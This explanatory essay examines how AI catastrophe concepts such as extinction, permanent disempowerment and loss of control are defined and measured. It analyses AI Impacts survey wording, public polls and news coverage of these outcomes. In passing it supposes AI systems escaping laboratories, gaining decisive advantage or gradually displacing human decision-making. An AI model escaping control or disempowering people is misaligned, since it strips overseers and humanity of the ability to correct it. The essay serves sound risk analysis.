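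Forecasters can avoid this by choosing an outcome that others can check. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a question about whether two more large democracies will become authoritarian by 2040, based on the Economist Intelligence Unit's existing classification of countries. Experts put the chance at roughly 25% if AI progress is rapid. Anyone can look up the result in 2040, but it will be little evidence of whether humanity as a whole has permanently lost influence.

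### How wording changes the estimates

Surveys provide some evidence of what happens when one question covers several outcomes. The think tank AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. In 2023 it used three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and no researcher saw more than one.

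| What might cause extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Human inability to control AI is one way AI advances could lead to this outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

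The medians exaggerate the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across the three versions, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% ranged only from about 41% to 51%, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once that share passes half. But the 3.2-point gap between the means is unlikely to be due to chance in samples of this size, and the first two versions also had medians of 5% and 10% in 2022.

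The format of the answer also matters. For another question in 2023, researchers had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, an average of only 9%. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered the estimate, even though one would expect the assumption to raise it.

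None of these questions shows how researchers would divide their estimates between extinction and disempowerment. Consider two people who both answer 10%.

| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 9% | 1% |
| Permanent disempowerment that people survive | 1% | 9% |
| Answer to the combined question | 10% | 10% |

They would probably disagree about what to do, but the survey would record them as agreeing.

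AI Impacts collected the next round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. With all three versions combined, the mean was 18.2%, and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. Views still differed widely, with a quarter of the answers at or below 1% and a quarter at or above 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

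The doubling of the median again overstates the change, since the mean rose by only about two points. The response rate was just 10%, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Portfolio warns that the figures are not estimates of extinction alone.

Some journalists overlooked that distinction in the earlier results. IT Brew's *What’s so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) described the 5% as the chance of AI causing human extinction. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the combined question and called their answers estimates of "existential risk". That label is correct under Bostrom's definition but not under Critch's narrower one. The models' answers are not independent evidence about the risk because, as Kauk notes, they probably echo published surveys.

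News reports can merge the outcomes without a survey. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such a loss of control could end in extinction, but Christiano does not mention extinction in the quoted words. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an estimate by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, that AI has a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade. It also quotes Krueger's concern that "we are handing over more and more power" to AI, which could be right even if Hubinger's estimate were far too high.

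Two surveys of the American public asked about extinction and control separately. In 2023, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% of participants agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 5% of participants agreed with both statements. The two answers can be consistent, because people could use an AI they fully controlled to kill everyone.

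SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that humans would become unable to control it. At least 10% therefore considered loss of control likely but not destruction, so many people evidently distinguish between the two outcomes when asked about both. The poll did not ask whether the loss of control would be permanent.

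Differences between surveys can have other causes too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the AI Impacts question, three times the researchers' mean in 2023. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, the wording was slightly different, and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number. More than two years of AI progress also separated the surveys. With all these differences, the comparison can't show how much the wording contributed.

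Changes in definition also make trends hard to follow. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* compares the results with estimates from participants at an earlier conference, who had estimated only the chance of extinction from "superintelligent AI" by 2100. If those participants thought such extinction made up less than a quarter of all existential risk from AI, much of the apparent difference would disappear. The commenter finds that unlikely but has to guess, because the earlier question left out the other outcomes.

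### False alarms, responsibility and remedies

Even a precise concept could lead people to work on the wrong things. According to the argument from priorities, governments and researchers have limited time and money, and a broad term wastes both by producing too many warnings, making it unclear who should respond, and grouping together problems that need different solutions.

Too many false alarms could lead people to ignore real ones, and Stix and colleagues add that people may fail to recognise early warnings without a usable definition. If an agency can investigate 200 reports a year but receives 2,000 under the single heading "loss of control", choosing at random gives it a 10% chance of investigating the most serious one. If developers honestly grade their reports by severity, the agency can start with the worst.

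Using one heading also makes responsibility hard to assign. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought that developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors, such as governments and regulators, had the most responsibility for the 24 risks. A developer can repair a faulty test environment within weeks, but no single developer can end an arms race between states. A government that tells companies to "prevent loss of control" may leave the arms race to people who cannot stop it.

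The remedies differ too. An emergency shutdown system may stop an AI agent that has escaped from a laboratory, but it won't help legislators who no longer understand the laws they pass. Critch describes a similar confusion around the term "AI safety". People concerned about extinction used it as a euphemism, and he often heard them say that self-driving car navigation was not really AI safety, which would reasonably seem strange to engineers who try to prevent car crashes.

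Another complaint is that speculative scenarios distract society from harms AI already does, such as discrimination, lost privacy and weakened labour rights. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports this view and criticises the way AI Impacts framed its question. The objection applies better to extinction than to gradual disempowerment, because someone who worries that AI will make workers unnecessary has good reason to care about labour rights now.

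People can also take extreme risks seriously without putting them first. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 83% of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, but only 46% were that concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which just 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

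Defenders of the wider concepts can reply that a narrow term directs attention to the final stage before a catastrophe, when people have the fewest options left. If states need ten years to negotiate and enforce limits on automated armies, a warning that comes when one AI system is almost able to defeat everyone may come eight or nine years too late.

This is a good reason to watch for early signs of lost influence, but not to call each sign a catastrophe. A warning sign is useful because it appears before the catastrophe, and it doesn't have to be as bad as one. For example, an official could treat a growing number of ignored court orders as a warning without claiming that humanity has lost control of its future.

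### Was the original concept too narrow?

The concept of decisive strategic advantage may lead to the opposite mistake. Someone who learns the case for AI risk as a story about one system that suddenly pulls ahead might think they can refute the whole case by showing that fast takeoff is unlikely, but this would refute only the arguments that depend on fast takeoff. Some critics avoid this mistake. Hanson, for example, objected to the economics of Christiano's slow scenario.

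Ruling out a fast takeoff may lower the risk of catastrophe without removing it. Suppose someone thinks a fast takeoff has a 30% chance of happening and would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe, while a slow one would carry a 10% risk. The total risk is 12% + 7% = 19%. If this person becomes certain that takeoff will be slow, the risk falls to 10%. That is a large drop, but a 10% risk would still justify a great deal of work.

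Several of Grace and Young's ten arguments don't require a dominant system. In one, AI becomes so much better at making decisions that people hand over nearly all of them and end up like a child monarch surrounded by more competent advisers. In another, events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices. In a third, AI may intensify competition and so lead to results none of the competitors wanted.

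Each of these arguments has counterarguments unrelated to takeoff speed. People already use software that is far better than they are at particular tasks, and it generally does what they want. AI could speed up human decision-making along with everything else. It is also unclear whether AI would make competition worse overall. A critic has to answer each of the ten arguments separately, but Grace and Young point out that several may describe the same route to the same disaster in different terms, rather than independent dangers.

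Critics can fairly complain if people who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe move to a new scenario whenever an old one fails. The change is legitimate only if the new scenario has premises that could turn out to be false. A bare claim that humanity will somehow lose influence does not meet this condition, but the argument for gradual disempowerment does, because it would fail if institutions continued to serve people they no longer needed.

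### Keeping several thresholds

A compromise is to keep several thresholds and give each its own name. In the simplest proposal, Critch calls very bad outcomes other than extinction "societal-scale risks", partly so that people working on them don't have to argue about whether they are as bad as extinction. Stix and colleagues take the same approach with their three degrees of loss of control, although these leave out disempowerment.

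Stix and colleagues note that "loss of control" in the nuclear sector can mean either a chain reaction like the one at Chernobyl or the loss of a licensed radioactive source. The international scale for nuclear events avoids this ambiguity by sorting events into seven numbered levels, of which the lowest three are called "incidents" and the highest four "accidents".

A single scale would work less well for AI because the thresholds have no fixed order, so it is more useful to treat them as separate questions. A government could gain a decisive strategic advantage and leave everyone else's influence intact. Humanity could also gradually lose its influence without anyone gaining such an advantage. A pandemic caused by a malfunctioning AI might kill everyone while human institutions were still in charge.

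More terms can also cause more confusion. IT Brew dropped half of a two-part question, so journalists may not preserve four or five separate definitions. Advocates could quote whichever threshold gives the most or least alarming number. Researchers can limit both problems by publishing the estimates together and defining each outcome next to its figure, but they can't control what others repeat.

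Separating the outcomes matters less when one is likely to lead to another. It makes little difference to Carlsmith's 5.4% estimate for permanent disempowerment, because he thinks disempowerment would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepted his other figures but thought disempowerment had a 50% chance of being an existential catastrophe would put the total risk of existential catastrophe at 2.7%. Mowshowitz doubts that people would survive gradual disempowerment for long, so he sees it mostly as an early stage of extinction. A survey could test how common his view is by asking how likely permanent disempowerment is, and then how likely extinction would be within a century if it happened.
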